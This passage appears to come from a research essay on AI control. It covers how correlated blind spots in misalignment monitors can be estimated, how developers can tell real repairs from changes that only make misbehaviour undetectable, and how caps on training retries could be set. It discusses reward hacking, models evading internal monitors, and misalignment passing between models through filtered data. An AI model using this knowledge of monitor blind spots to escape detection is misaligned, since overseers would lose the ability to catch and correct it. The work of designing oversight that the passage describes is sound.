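These are all judges of ordinary tasks. A probe, a honeypot and a chain-of-thought monitor differ much more than two language models do, so their misses may be less correlated. That is a reason to prefer a mix of them, but the correlation still needs to be measured.

### Estimating how often monitors miss together

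Estimating shared misses from the cases where monitors disagree gives too low a number when the monitors share a blind spot. Take two of the monitors with the shared blind spot and 1,000 misaligned runs. Both monitors catch 853, each catches another 47 that the other misses, and both miss 53. Ecologists use the overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate how many animals they never caught. The same method applied here estimates that both monitors missed 47 × 47 ÷ 853, or fewer than three runs, which is about a twentieth of the true number. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the two monitors' misses are unrelated.

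Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general result for judges that give numerical scores. If every judge rates an answer one point too high, the scores look exactly as they would if the judges were accurate and the answer were one point better. No analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so developers need outside evidence of the answer's true quality. That evidence can also contain random error, which looks just like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside sources, ideally of different kinds, whose errors are unrelated.

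The most direct outside evidence about misalignment monitors comes from models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Developers would run every monitor on each model and count how often all of them miss. Correlations between pairs of monitors are easier to measure, but a result by Chen, cited by Afrin and Shihab, shows that they don't determine how often all the monitors miss together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of misaligned models, and every pair misses 1% together, as independent monitors would. All three could still miss together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, whereas full independence would give 0.1%.

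Developers can test monitors on models built to be misaligned and count how often every monitor misses the same model. If this joint miss rate is high, a small number of test models will reveal it. If at least one monitor catches each of 59 models, developers can rule out a joint miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 models. The test models would also have to resemble the misaligned models that training really produces, and people who overlooked some kind of fault when designing the monitors may well overlook it again when building the test cases.

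Bowman's essay for Anthropic proposes a harder test. Researchers who know every monitor in use try to build a misaligned model that passes them all and still takes some fake harmful action. If they succeed, they have found a gap that developers can try to close. If they fail, Bowman counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because many possible misaligned models remain untested.

### Repairing the cause or removing the flag

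Better monitors let fewer misaligned runs pass, but training produces fewer of those runs only if developers repair the cause. Properly repairing a coding task that rewards cheating should reduce both open and concealed cheating, which would put the coefficient R above 1. Adjusting the instructions until models stop mentioning their plans might reduce only open cheating.

For example, suppose that 30% of runs are aligned, 60% are detectably misaligned and 10% are undetectably misaligned. One change to training prevents nine in ten cases of both kinds of misalignment. The monitor then flags 6% of runs, and about 1% of the runs that pass are misaligned. Another change prevents no misalignment but makes the detectable cases undetectable. The monitor then flags nothing, and 70% of the runs that pass are misaligned. A developer who judged the changes only by how many runs the monitor flags would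 choose the second.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes the same choice in practice. When reward hacking surges, a developer can fix the grader the model was exploiting and branch off from a point before the surge, or it can add training data meant to overwrite the behaviour. Each response can be sensible on its own, but a long series of them is a form of optimisation.

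A response that seems to remove the cause of misbehaviour may not do so. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let a model learn to reward hack, filtered the hacks out of its outputs and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still reward hacked and was misaligned. The post suggests that one model can pass a trait to another through data that shows no sign of it. As an alternative to simple penalties, the post proposes asking a judge to describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, extracting a principle from the descriptions and training the model to reason from that principle. This might also correct hidden versions of the same fault, but the post offers no experimental evidence that it does.

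Developers can test whether a repair has removed the cause of misbehaviour by putting the suspected cause back. If they suspect a faulty grader, for example, they can start two small runs from the same checkpoint, one with the grader and one without it, and check whether the misbehaviour appears only in the first. They can also predict, before the rerun, what else should change. If the grader caused a general habit of cheating, removing it should also reduce cheating on tasks that weren't used in the diagnosis, and a held-out monitor should detect less of it. The tests should include prompts that resemble the original faulty data, since Dubiński and colleagues found that repaired models could pass the usual questions and fail on those. A repair that succeeds on the first attempt is stronger evidence than one that succeeds on the tenth, because if an irrelevant change has a 5% chance of making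 a flag disappear, ten such changes have a 40% chance of doing so at least once.

These checks work best when the fault can be traced to a specific part of training. Apollo Research contrasts a broken dataset, which developers can remove, with a general pressure spread over hundreds of training environments, which small experiments may not reproduce. It also expects that rushed teams will tend to diagnose a broken dataset, because that is easier to fix.

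### Limits on retries

Bowman doesn't specify a maximum number of rounds, but a developer could calculate one from the rate at which all the monitors miss together. In the worst case, where every run is misaligned, the shared blind spot gives a 10% chance that at least one run passes within two attempts and a 23% chance within five. With three independent monitors, the chance stays within 10% for 105 attempts. A developer willing to accept a 10% risk would therefore set the cap at two attempts if the monitors share the blind spot and at 105 if they are independent, but it may never have measured how correlated their misses are.

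A cap on the number of training runs limits the total chance of releasing a misaligned model. In informed reruns, it also limits how much the monitor's verdicts can shape the training procedure. Developers have to set the cap before the first run, because after eight failures a ninth attempt looks cheap compared with the money already spent, and anyone setting the cap then knows whether the current model would fall within it.

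A cap does little unless somebody counts the attempts, including those on small models. Apollo Research proposes "process reviews", in which a developer records every intervention during a run and the observation that prompted it, then shares the record with an outside reviewer. For a rollback policy, the record would need to include abandoned runs and any change to a monitor's threshold. Reviewers wouldn't need the training data itself, so developers would risk fewer secrets than in a full inspection, and the review could happen during training without delaying a release. Apollo Research says the main weakness is that nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable. Informal influence can also go unrecorded, such as a hunch about the next dataset that an engineer gets from reading transcripts.

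The developer also needs a rule for responding to flags before the cap is reached. Repeated flags are evidence against a recipe of unknown quality, so after a second flag of the same kind, the developer could forbid another large run until a small experiment has reproduced and removed the fault. If the flags continue, the developer would change the whole plan, as Bowman recommends when failures keep recurring in the same way. Some findings should halt reruns immediately. Bowman's examples include a model that misbehaves in a honeypot while monitors of its internals detect nothing wrong, which suggests that the model is evading those monitors.

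Agreeing on such rules in advance matters most for flags from internal monitors. Redwood Research argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action if they can't see any harmful behaviour. It suggests the evidence might still trigger an earlier commitment, perhaps even a legally binding contract between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less so.

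### Competition, cost and keeping the flagged model

One objection is that a developer under pressure will abandon these rules once they become burdensome. Bowman accepts that each retry may require discarding much of an expensive run, and that his strategy works only if competitors and regulators leave enough time for it. He also says that a developer can prudently investigate more warning signs when it has good reason to believe others aren't taking much greater risks. He thinks delay has downsides for safety too, because a developer that is slow to trust its models can't use them for alignment research.

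The pressure was visible in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Axios journalists said OpenAI had "blink[ed] first", days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were also preparing to go public.

High training costs roughly limit the number of retries, since a developer that can afford only three large runs will never reach a hundred. But they also make it more tempting to patch the flagged model quickly instead of rolling back, and to accept a borderline pass instead of training again. Cheap safeguards, such as a record of attempts and a monitor kept in reserve, are therefore the easiest to defend under competition. A hard cap on retries is the hardest to defend because the developer can lose a whole model, and it probably needs enforcement from outside the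 company.

Developers can also get some use from a failed run by keeping the flagged model for study. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes such models as valuable demonstrations and clues. Researchers can also vary the situation in which they caught the model to collect more examples, search old logs with an improved monitor for incidents they missed, and test whether a proposed repair works on a fault that arose naturally. They can run their other monitors on the model to see which would have missed it. This gives them a real case for estimating how often monitors miss the same models, although a collection of caught models can never include one that every monitor missed.

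Storing the weights costs almost nothing compared with training them. Running the model is riskier, since it needs the same containment as any other system known to misbehave. Researchers would also have to keep transcripts of their tests out of later training data, because a future model could learn how the monitors work from them.
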